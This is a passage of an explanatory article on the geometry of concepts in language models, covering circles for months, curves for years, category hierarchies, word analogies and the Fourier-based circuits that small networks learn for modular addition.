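In general, the eigenvectors of M* have to be computed numerically, but Karkada and colleagues found a pattern that makes an exact solution possible. They assume that for a family of words such as the months, co-occurrence beyond chance depends only on how far apart two words are in time or space. The entry in M* for January and March should then be the same as the entry for June and August. They call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both words by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged.

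Number the months from 0 to 11, and let C_r be the entry in M* for two months that are r apart around the year. Now take the wave cos(2πnj/12), which assigns a number to each month j and goes through n full cycles per year. Multiplying it by the matrix gives

Σ_r C_r cos(2πn(j + r)/12) = cos(2πnj/12) × Σ_r C_r cos(2πnr/12)

Expanding the cosine of a sum also produces sine terms, but they cancel because the months r ahead and r behind have the same C. The matrix only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector and the last sum is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same n is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue.

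Eigenvectors therefore come in pairs of equal size. Plotting the two waves of a pair against each other places month j on a circle at the angle 2πnj/12. For n = 1, the months go round once in calendar order. For n = 2 they go round twice, so January and July land on the same point. (At n = 0 every month has the same value, which disappears when one subtracts the average, and at n = 6 there is only a single wave, which alternates between neighbouring months.)

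Symmetry does not determine which of these circles is the largest. That depends on how C changes with distance. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that it falls off roughly exponentially. The one clear exception was the entry for a month paired with itself, which adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and so doesn't affect their order. If a full year has length 2 and σ is the distance over which co-occurrence drops by a factor of about 2.7, then for many closely spaced words the eigenvalues are

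a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

and the radius of circle n is proportional to a_n.

If σ = 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the first three values are about 0.29, 0.09 and 0.04. The once-a-year circle has about three times the variance of the twice-a-year circle and almost seven times that of the next. The exact formula for twelve months gives similar values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, with the first circle accounting for 56 per cent of the variance among the months.

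A plot of the first two principal components shows only that circle. A third component adds one of the twice-a-year waves, so the loop rises and falls twice per turn, like the edge of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues call the result "calendar Pringles". The shape matches the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral. Researchers call these smaller, faster waves *ripples*. On this theory, they have the same origin as the circle.

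The circle depends on the gradual decline as much as on the symmetry. With σ = 0.05, or about nine days, the first three values would be 0.098, 0.091 and 0.082. The text would be just as symmetric, but the months would be almost equally far from one another and no circle would stand out.

### Years and places

Years do not repeat, so the ends of the sequence affect the solution. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, again with an exponential decline. The eigenvectors are still sine and cosine waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If time runs from −1 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the first three waves have frequencies of about 2.29, 3.47 and 5.09, whereas a repeating sequence would allow only multiples of π. Their variances are about 0.43, 0.25 and 0.13. The first coordinate rises through most of the period and turns back slightly near the ends. The second is high in the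 middle and low towards both ends. Together they trace a horseshoe with its ends bent inwards, and the faster waves add ripples.

It may seem odd that a *linear* probe can read the year from such a curve. The probe adds up the coordinates with suitable weights, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. With more components it has faster waves available, so the approximation improves. For positions in D dimensions and a probe that uses the top r components, the theory gives an upper limit on the best achievable squared error, as a share of the total variation in position:

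ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ((r/V_D)^(1/D) − √D/2)

V_D is the volume of a D-dimensional ball of radius one. In one dimension, V_D is 2 and the limit is about 1.2/(r − 1), which is 0.14 for ten components and 0.06 for twenty. In two dimensions, as on a map, the error shrinks only as 1/√r for large r, so halving it takes about four times as many components. This shrinking error would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could read dates and coordinates from language models with linear probes even if the underlying shapes are curved.

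Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years, tested them on the remaining years, and repeated this 100 times for each number of components. The error on the training years shrank at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years peaked at 60 components, where a probe has just enough freedom to fit any 60 labels exactly. Penalizing large weights removed the peak. The proof applies to cycles, and the range of years has two ends, so applying the proof to years is an extrapolation.

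### Comparisons with trained models

Karkada and colleagues predicted the shapes for months and years from word co-occurrence counts alone. They used 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with the 25,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary. They counted pairs of words at most 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. They estimated σ from these counts and calculated the curves without fitting them to any model's activations. They then compared the curves with word embeddings and with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

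The months formed the predicted circle and the years the predicted open curve in both. A further test treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The word embeddings of the 365 dates traced a closed loop with the predicted ripples.

The match with Gemma is stronger evidence than the match with word embeddings because Gemma's activations weren't calculated from M*. Karkada and colleagues calculated the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M* instead of running word2vec, so the embeddings had to follow M*. That comparison tests only whether symmetry and an exponential decline describe the text well. The theory roughly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that about half the eigenvalues of M* are negative, while the simple version of the theory assumes none are.

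Two deviations from the predicted shape for years come from something other than distance in time. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that they are not interchangeable with others. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations because the model splits numbers into separate digits.

For places, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the researchers computed the eigenvectors numerically, from a matrix in which co-occurrence declines exponentially with the distance between two states' centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, like a gradient from one coast to the other. The researchers found similar gradients in word embeddings, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in Gemma 2 2B. This test is looser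 than the one for months. They chose the matrix's two constants by eye instead of measuring them, though they report that the patterns hardly depend on the choice. Many other smooth functions of distance would presumably have produced similar gradients. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

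Word embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even without data on how often months appear near one another. Karkada and colleagues removed that data by setting the entry in M* for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months were still in the right order around the circle, and their Gram matrix came close to the original co-occurrences, even though the embeddings were not computed directly from them.

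The explanation is that many other words carry the same information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". To formalise this, the researchers treat the time of year t as a hidden variable that makes each word more or less likely:

P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i))

Here t_i is the time of year when word i is most common, and g is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through t, one can multiply their probabilities and average over the year. The terms with a single g vanish, which leaves

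P_ij = P_iP_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(t)g(t + Δ). Co-occurrence now depends only on the time between the two words. The symmetry that the theory first assumed follows from the hidden variable, and it applies to every seasonal word.

The model also explains why the deletion had so little effect. With N seasonal words spread over the year, the eigenvalue of the yearly wave is a sum of N terms, so it grows in proportion to N. Deleting the 12-by-12 block changes any eigenvalue by at most 12 times the block's largest entry, regardless of N. For large N, the leading eigenvectors and the months' positions along them therefore barely change.

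Whether the circle survives depends on the number of dimensions. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros too, and the circle might disappear. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, which come from the whole vocabulary, so it discards the edit, which helps preserve the circle.

The researchers checked this with much smaller vocabularies. Without any month–month co-occurrences, they could recover the circle from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not from the twelve months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen". It is unsurprising that the seasonal words helped, since the researchers identified them by how well their vectors aligned with those of the months. But adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly, which suggests that there is a weak seasonal signal throughout the vocabulary.

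This result makes it harder to test a statistical explanation by changing the data. Changing the co-occurrences within one family of words may have no effect even if the explanation is correct. A test would have to change the seasonal signal across the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues also made their deletion in a table of word statistics and didn't retrain a language model on altered text.

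### What distance along the curve means

Modell and colleagues study the same shapes, starting from the feature itself. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them, such as the hues on a colour wheel or the days of a year. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. Under these assumptions, the representation has the same topology as the feature, so a line of values becomes an open curve and a cycle becomes a loop.

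To get lengths as well, they assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity of the two directions is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For vectors u and v of length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

A short step of size d therefore covers a length of about √(−2g′(0)) d in activation space. Because these lengths add up, distance *along* the curve is proportional to distance between the values, even where the straight-line distance between two points is not.

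They tested this by estimating distances along the curve from chains of nearest neighbours. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation between distance along the curve and distance in days was 0.97. The fit for colours was weaker. The years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart for a linear scale. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. They chose it after the linear scale failed, so the fit needs confirmation on another model.

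The logarithmic scale is a problem for translation symmetry because it makes the distance between two neighbouring years depend on how recent they are. Wikipedia's word counts looked approximately symmetric. The mismatch could arise because GPT-2 learned from different text, or because Modell and colleagues looked at activations from a middle layer.

The two theories also disagree about very small distances. Under an exponential decline, similarity drops in proportion to d, not d². If the curve keeps all its ripples, its measured length then grows without limit as the measuring steps get finer. Keeping only the first few waves makes the curve smooth, and distance along it is again proportional to distance in time. This fits an observation by Modell and colleagues that simple distances appeared in text embeddings only after they had reduced the vectors to a few principal components. They doubted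 that the remaining components were just noise, since these often had a clear structure too.

They also explain the bends differently. A network that only has to read off the year could use a simple arc. If the curve bends through more dimensions, a linear readout can compute more functions of the year, such as its square, for the next layer to use. This advantage is plausible, but they offer it as a working hypothesis and didn't test it. Karkada and colleagues found ripples in word embeddings, which have no later layers to benefit from them, so ripples can form without being useful. Usefulness could still affect how large they become in a language model.

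### Between one weekday and the next

A smooth curve drawn through the points for the seven days of the week suggests that positions between the days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where the representation of "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and that of "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B but interpret it differently. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next weekday changed the model's prediction of an hour by about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, which they took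 from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The layer 28 activations changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. In 49,678 web page excerpts ending in a weekday, the preceding text shifted all seven weekdays together and did not rotate them into the gaps. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They are cautious about the evidence from layer 2, because the weekday names in the model's output account for a substantial part of the pattern.

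This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which assigns positions only to words, not to the space between them. English has no single word for a time halfway between Monday and Tuesday, but it does have dates for the times between January and February. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates as words, the dates filled in the loop. A smooth representation may therefore require inputs that take the intermediate values.

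### Words that need their context

All the proofs are for models with one fixed vector per word. Karkada and colleagues suggest the results carry over to language models because those models learn simple correlations between words before more complex ones. Context then changes each word's vector in ways the theory doesn't cover.

The clearest example is "May", which is usually a verb in Wikipedia, so its word embedding mixes the month with an unrelated meaning and lies off the circle. The researchers excluded it when computing the principal components for their main word-embedding plots. In a language model, "May" is also out of place at every layer when it is the whole prompt. After "The month of the year is", it starts out of place but moves towards its position on the circle over successive layers. Since the layers don't correct "May" when it appears alone, the correction must come from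 information that attention brings in from the other words. The theory predicts where "May" should end up once its meaning is clear, but not how the network moves it there or how many layers that takes.

Other features depend much more on context. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied ordered properties such as bracket depth, code indentation and table position in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. They argue that a curve is present from the embedding layer if the token itself determines the value, and that otherwise attention builds it over several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, one principal component accounted for 78 per cent of the variance between average activations for different bracket depths at the lowest layer and 98 per cent at the highest. For table rows, the corresponding figures were 44 and 74 per cent.

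The bracket result only weakly supports the first half of that claim. A bracket's depth depends on the brackets before it, and the probes were nearly perfect in training but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on new examples. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes relied on accidental links between particular bracket characters and depths.

They found no orderly curve for the magnitude of numbers, although linear probes could partly predict it. Gemma splits a number into digits, so its magnitude depends on how many digits there are and not on any one token. A theory that gives each word a fixed position therefore doesn't apply to numbers split this way, even though numbers seem as natural a candidate for a curve as years.

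## Animals and plants: how categories and subcategories are arranged

A bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism. WordNet, a database of English words, records such "is a" relations as a hierarchy of broader and narrower categories. These categories don't vary along a circle or a line as months and years do, because nothing lies halfway between a bird and a fish. Language models also arrange them in a regular way, which one explanation derives from what a model must be able to do and a competing one from how often words appear near one another.

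### Steering between birds and fish

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) gave the functional explanation in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Suppose we add a vector to a model's final activation to make the next word more likely to be an animal. If the vector represents "animal" and nothing else, it should not affect whether that animal is a bird or a fish.

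A model scores each possible next token y by the inner product of the final activation with that token's output vector, g(y). Adding a vector u to the activation therefore changes the score by u · g(y). To leave the relative probabilities of all animals unchanged, u must have the same inner product, b, with every animal word. It must also have the same inner product with every other word, and one can choose the origin so that this is zero. Park and colleagues take u to have length one and define the concept vector as ℓ_animal = bu. They prove that such vectors, if they exist, satisfy several relations, including these three:

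ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal

ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_fish

ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_fish

The vector for "bird" is the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron, and moving between the corners doesn't change how strongly "animal" is present. The theorem describes what concept vectors must look like if they have these properties, but doesn't explain why training would produce vectors with these properties.

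The angles also depend on how the researchers choose to transform the space. Applying an invertible matrix to the final activations can change the angles, but it leaves the model's predictions the same if the output vectors are transformed to compensate. Park and colleagues use *whitening*, which transforms the output vectors so that the whole vocabulary varies equally in every direction. All the right angles they report are in this whitened space.

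The researchers tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept vector from 70 per cent of the category's words and held out the rest. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. For nouns, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the average for held-out members also dropped to about 0.

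They also report that adding the vector difference between two broad categories to the activation left the choice between their subcategories unchanged. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the change in relative scores is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, whatever the activation was. The steering experiment therefore only tests the output matrix again, not the earlier layers.

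### Right angles without meaning

The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and an earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, argue that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere. They report similar plots for categories made of random words and for untrained output vectors. Whitening pushes vectors towards right angles, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

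A further problem is that even a meaningless category can produce a right angle, as a simplified version of an example in the post shows. Suppose we declare three unrelated words a category, and their vectors are orthogonal and have length one. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the category's vector is the average of the three. Its squared length and its inner product with each word's vector are both 1/3. If we call one of the words a subcategory, the difference between its vector and the category's vector is therefore exactly orthogonal to the category's vector. This right angle arises only because the larger set includes the smaller one.

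In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and confirmed that set inclusion alone produces orthogonality. A new control estimated each concept from a separately chosen part of its words, which disrupts the inclusion. The orthogonality then disappeared for shuffled output vectors but remained for the real ones. The disappearance is expected because, in the example above, a category and subcategory estimated from different words would have an inner product of 0 instead of 1/3. Real bird words still resemble other animal words, even when the animal vector is estimated without them. Meaning therefore contributes to the right angles in Gemma, but plots of orthogonal categories are weak evidence of this without the control.

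### A tree of seven words

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the same geometry without mentioning steering. They start from M*, the normalised co-occurrence matrix whose leading eigenvectors supply the coordinates of word embeddings. They assume that its entry for two words depends only on how many steps apart the words are in the WordNet hierarchy. From a text corpus, they estimated that the entry falls roughly as

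f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps.

In one example, "organism" is at the top of the hierarchy, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal".

| Steps apart | Example | f(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and itself | 1.967 |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 |
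| 4 | bird and flower | 0.014 |

Swapping "bird" and "fish" changes no distances in the tree, because both are equally far from every other word. Swapping the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch also preserves the distances. M* depends only on distances, so it stays the same after either swap. For each swap, we can therefore choose eigenvectors of M* that either stay the same or change sign.

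The simplest one that changes sign has +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the rest. Multiplying it by M* gives f(0) − f(2) for "bird" and the negative of that for "fish". For any other word, the two contributions cancel. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

The split between "flower" and "tree" has the same eigenvalue.

For the split between plants and animals, let "plant" have the value p and let "flower" and "tree" have the value q. The animal branch has the same values with a minus sign, and "organism" has 0. Multiplying by M* and comparing the entries for "plant" and "flower" gives

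[f(0) − f(2)]p + 2[f(1) − f(3)]q = λp

[f(1) − f(3)]p + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]q = λq

or, in numbers,

1.801p + 1.047q = λp

0.524p + 2.105q = λq

These equations have a nonzero solution only if λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0, so λ is 2.71 or 1.20. For the larger eigenvalue, q = 0.87p, which puts all the plants on one side and all the animals on the other.

The broad split is larger because more words contribute to it. "Plant" against "animal" alone would give 1.80, the same as "bird" against "fish", since both pairs are two steps apart. The words below "plant" and "animal" raise the value to 2.71 because each co-occurs more with words in its own branch than with words in the other. Nava and Wyart prove that in any complete binary tree, if f decreases with distance, the leading split of a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a smaller branch inside it. The leading eigenvectors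 therefore separate broad categories before narrow ones.

The largest eigenvalue, about 3.47, belongs to a pattern that has the same sign for all seven words and varies only with their level in the tree. The plant–animal split comes second, and the two finer splits tie for third at 1.80. Because their eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of the bird–fish and flower–tree splits is also an eigenvector, and a plot of real data may show a mixture. The next eigenvalue, 1.73, belongs to another pattern that varies only by level, and it is close enough to 1.80 that a little noise could mix that pattern in too.

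Two of Park and colleagues' relations follow directly if we use word vectors in place of concept vectors. In the ideal case, the inner products of word vectors equal the entries of M*, so

animal · (bird − fish) = f(1) − f(1) = 0

The same cancellation makes "animal" minus "plant" orthogonal to "bird" minus "fish". A category's vector is only approximately orthogonal to the difference between a subcategory and that category. If we average the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish" to get a concept vector for animals, and subtract it from "bird", the cosine between the difference and the concept vector is −0.04. But the average includes "bird", and set inclusion alone would give about the same result.

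### Tests on WordNet subtrees

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on many complete binary trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. They used only words that had a single meaning among the candidates and a matching token in Gemma 2B, and skipped any ineligible words that came between eligible ones. Because WordNet allows a word to have several parents, they chose one parent for each word. They built word embeddings from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of M*, then compared both these embeddings and Gemma's output vectors with the fitted exponential.

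Since equal eigenvalues allow mixtures, they compared whole subspaces instead of single eigenvectors. Let the columns of V_k be the top k eigenvectors in theory and those of U_k the top k in the data. Their score is

g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀV_k‖²

where the double bars mean that one squares all the entries of the matrix and adds them up. The score is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and averages k/15 if they are unrelated. They also summed g(k) − k/15 over all k, which gives about 0 by chance and 7 for a perfect match.

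On both measures, word embeddings and Gemma's output vectors matched the theory substantially better than a baseline with the vectors shuffled among the words. This was true for trees under "organism", for trees under "cognition" and across all eligible starting words. Nava and Wyart found similar results with and without whitening, so whitening alone does not explain the match.

As with the months, the match with Gemma is stronger evidence than the match with the word embeddings, which come directly from M*. But beating shuffling is a weak test, since almost any arrangement that puts related words together would do so. Nava and Wyart's assumption also describes the average co-occurrence at each distance, and individual pairs vary around that average.

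They then repeated Park and colleagues' test of the angle between a category and the refinement of its subcategory. Each refinement was nearly orthogonal to its category, both in Gemma and in artificial embeddings calculated from the fitted exponential, which have no steering requirement. In both, the angles were clearly different when the researchers assigned each category the wrong parent. However, a wrong parent usually lacks the child's words as well as its meaning, so this baseline can't separate meaning from set inclusion. The researchers estimated each concept from an independently chosen 70 per cent of its words, but two such samples still share many words.

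### King, man, woman and queen

Some properties cut across categories instead of dividing one category into smaller ones. A well-known example is gender in word embeddings, where king − man + woman lands near queen. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives this relation from paraphrase, where one word can stand in for a combination of others. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives it from attributes that affect co-occurrence independently.

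Take two attributes. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let w be +1 for female words and −1 for male ones. In the simplest version of the model, two words with the same value of an attribute co-occur 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two with different values 1 − s times as often. The factors for the attributes multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the pointwise mutual information of two words is

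c + γ_r r r′ + γ_w w w′

where γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)) for each attribute and c is a constant. Apart from the constant, the word vectors (√γ_r r, √γ_w w) have exactly these inner products. If s = 0.5 for both attributes, γ is 0.55 and the four words form a square. If one attribute affects co-occurrence more than the other, they form a rectangle. Either way, going from "man" to "king" is the same step as going from "woman" to "queen".

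Without the logarithm, the product also contains the term s_r s_w (rw)(r′w′), which adds a third coordinate proportional to rw, where rw is −1 for "king" and "woman" and +1 for "man" and "queen". In rw, king − man + woman therefore gives −3, while "queen" has +1. The analogy can still work in an embedding with few dimensions, which drops the extra coordinate because s_r s_w is smaller than s_r or s_w. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on 19,544 analogies in 13 families, using embeddings they computed from Wikipedia. Embeddings based on the logarithm were more accurate, and their accuracy levelled off in high dimensions, as the theory predicts.

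Earlier work found that the analogy persists even after every pair such as king–queen and man–woman is removed from the corpus. The circle of months also persisted after a similar deletion. Both persist because many other words carry the same information.

A hierarchy lacks these parallelograms because the difference between a bird and a fish does not apply to plants. In the seven-word tree, the flower–tree direction is orthogonal to the bird–fish direction, so flower − tree + fish does not give "bird". On the co-occurrence account, a family of words forms a parallelogram if its properties apply across the vocabulary, and a branching tree if they apply only within one branch.

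### Hierarchies in intermediate layers

Output vectors and word embeddings assign one fixed vector to each token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers, which let them include names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. They used hierarchies of locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, and kept only the facts for which a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly.

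*Linear Hierarchical Encoding* uses a linear map to approximate how the activation for "Osaka" affects a later activation for "Japan" in a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". The method fits a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Inverting the map gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of activations for places.

*Accuracy* is the share of test items whose activation has the largest inner product with the direction of the correct parent. *Causality* is the share for which subtracting the correct parent's direction and adding another's makes the other parent more probable in the model's output. On facts that all four models knew, the results for organisms were:

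| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The hierarchy is about as readable in Qwen3 14B as in Qwen3 8B, but changing it along these directions seldom changes the larger model's answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may use nonlinear representations for its prediction. In the Llama models, the directions clearly affect the output. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, although the same method failed to change the answer for LeBron James to tennis player.

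Both scores were highest when the method used only 150 to 250 of the thousands of dimensions in each activation space. Directions from one domain often worked fairly well for reading the hierarchy in another, but intervening with them was much less successful, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. A linear readout can therefore find information about parent categories in directions the model does not use in that domain.

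In plots of the directions, broad branches such as Africa and Asia formed separate clusters, which fits the coarse-to-fine order of the co-occurrence theory. The levels of the hierarchy also separated within each cluster, but this may be partly because each level had its own map.

The experiment doesn't show which layer the hierarchy forms in. The researchers chose each model's settings to give high scores, and they applied the interventions at every layer at once. Finding the layer would require measuring accuracy layer by layer and then intervening at single layers.

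### Separating function from statistics

Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful but "is not driven by" its function. Their evidence shows only that co-occurrence is enough to produce such a hierarchy in word embeddings. In a language model, the demands of prediction could still strengthen or reshape it. The interventions by Sakata and colleagues do not settle whether function drives the arrangement, since a model could learn it from word statistics and then use it.

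An experiment could better separate the explanations by making the hierarchy necessary for prediction but absent from the counts of word pairs. Changing how often words co-occur in the training text would not separate them cleanly, because any regularity in co-occurrence counts also helps a model predict the next word, and the change would therefore affect function too.

One could train a small transformer on invented nouns. Each text would contain a code word, a question, a noun and one of two answer words. One question would be whether the noun is a plant or an animal, and others would be about finer groups. If a question doesn't apply to a noun, the answer would be random. The code word would be chosen at random from two, one of which would swap the meanings of the answer words. Every noun would then appear equally often with every question, code word and answer, so counts of word pairs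 would contain no information about the hierarchy, but the network would still need the categories to answer correctly.

A theory based only on pair counts predicts that the nouns would not form a tree. If the trained network still separated plants from animals along its leading components and split the finer groups along smaller ones, the need to predict would be enough to produce this arrangement. The experimenters could also vary how often each question appears. If the bird–fish split grew when the network had to use it more often, its size would depend on its usefulness and not only on its level in the tree.

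## Modular addition: geometry shaped by a calculation

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 11 + 5 is 16, which becomes 4. Researchers train small networks on this task and represent the numbers from 0 to p − 1 as separate symbols, so the input doesn't show which number is larger. The trained networks often arrange the numbers on circles that look much like the month circles in language models.

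Co-occurrence can't produce these circles. In the complete table of sums, every number appears equally often with every other number. It also appears equally often with every answer, because for any a and any answer c, exactly one b gives that answer. Counts of pairs therefore contain no information about the order of the numbers, and the rule can be found only by looking at a, b and c together. The experiment with invented nouns suggested for hierarchies relies on the same kind of balance.

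### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly. The transformer turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

Take "five months after November" modulo 12, where each month is 30 degrees:

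1. Look up the cosine and sine of both angles. November is at 330 degrees, which gives (0.87, −0.50). Five is at 150 degrees, which gives (−0.87, 0.50).
2. Combine them with the identities for the sum of two angles. The cosine of the sum is cos a cos b − sin a sin b = −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.50, and the sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87.
3. Score every possible answer c with cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c, which equals cos(a + b − c). April, at 120 degrees, scores 1. March and May score 0.87, and October scores −1.

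This calculation never passes through the number 16. Going past December just means going past 360 degrees.

The second step multiplies values from a by values from b, which the transformer does approximately in its attention and MLP. The third step is linear in the results of the second, so the output matrix can do it.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the correct answer would score 1 and the two next to it 0.998, so the network uses several circles to separate them more clearly. The circle with frequency k places the number n at an angle of 2πkn/113, and the network relied on k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the five scores add up to 5 for the correct answer and 2.59 for the best wrong one, because answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance.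 Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### Why training would prefer waves

Part of the explanation is the symmetry of the task. Raising a by one always raises the answer by one, modulo p, whatever a and b are. Waves are the functions that handle such shifts most simply. If we write wave k as χ_k(x) = e^(2πikx/p), then, as a lemma in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states,

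χ_k(x + c) = χ_k(c) χ_k(x)

so a shift only multiplies the wave by a constant. The same fact made waves the eigenvectors of the months' co-occurrence matrix, but there the symmetry was in the text, and here it is in the task.

Symmetry alone does not explain why a trained neuron would use a single frequency, because any function of x, even a memorised table of answers, is a sum of waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive the single frequency from a preference for small weights. The *margin* is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, for the input where this difference is smallest. The researchers ask which network has the largest margin for a given total size of the weights.

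In their network, a neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c. Averaged over all inputs and all wrong answers, its contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ_{j≠0} û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j) is the amount of wave j in u. The sum of the squares of all these amounts is limited. Suppose the limit is 1. If the neuron puts everything into one frequency, u, v and w each get √(1/3), and their product is 0.19. If it splits everything evenly between two frequencies, each amount is √(1/6), and the two products add up to only 0.14. A neuron therefore does best with a single wave.

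The network as a whole needs every frequency because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. With all 56 frequencies for p = 113 at equal strength, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, a squaring activation function and training on all pairs. Its measure of weight size is based on the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, not the squared weights used in ordinary weight decay. It describes the best solution as the penalty on weights shrinks towards zero. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds this solution, though Morwani and colleagues' trained networks came close. When they used a ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the neurons were less pure, typically with about 90 per cent of their power at one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows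 that single-frequency weights can solve the task with a ReLU in a wide enough network, but not that training would produce them.

Changing the task gives better evidence that the task determines the geometry. Morwani and colleagues replaced addition with the composition of permutations of five objects. As their theory predicts, each trained neuron used a single "irreducible representation", the counterpart of a frequency for that operation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats addition and bitwise XOR as cases of one general task. For XOR, the corresponding waves take only the values 1 and −1, so they can't form a circle.

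### Which circles appear

The margin argument doesn't fully explain the visible circles. If all frequencies are equally strong, all the numbers are equally far from one another in p − 1 dimensions, and no circle stands out. Neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers, also predicts this arrangement, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that trained networks regularly show a two-dimensional circle instead. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only 5 of its 56 possible frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies in a two-layer network to the random initial weights.

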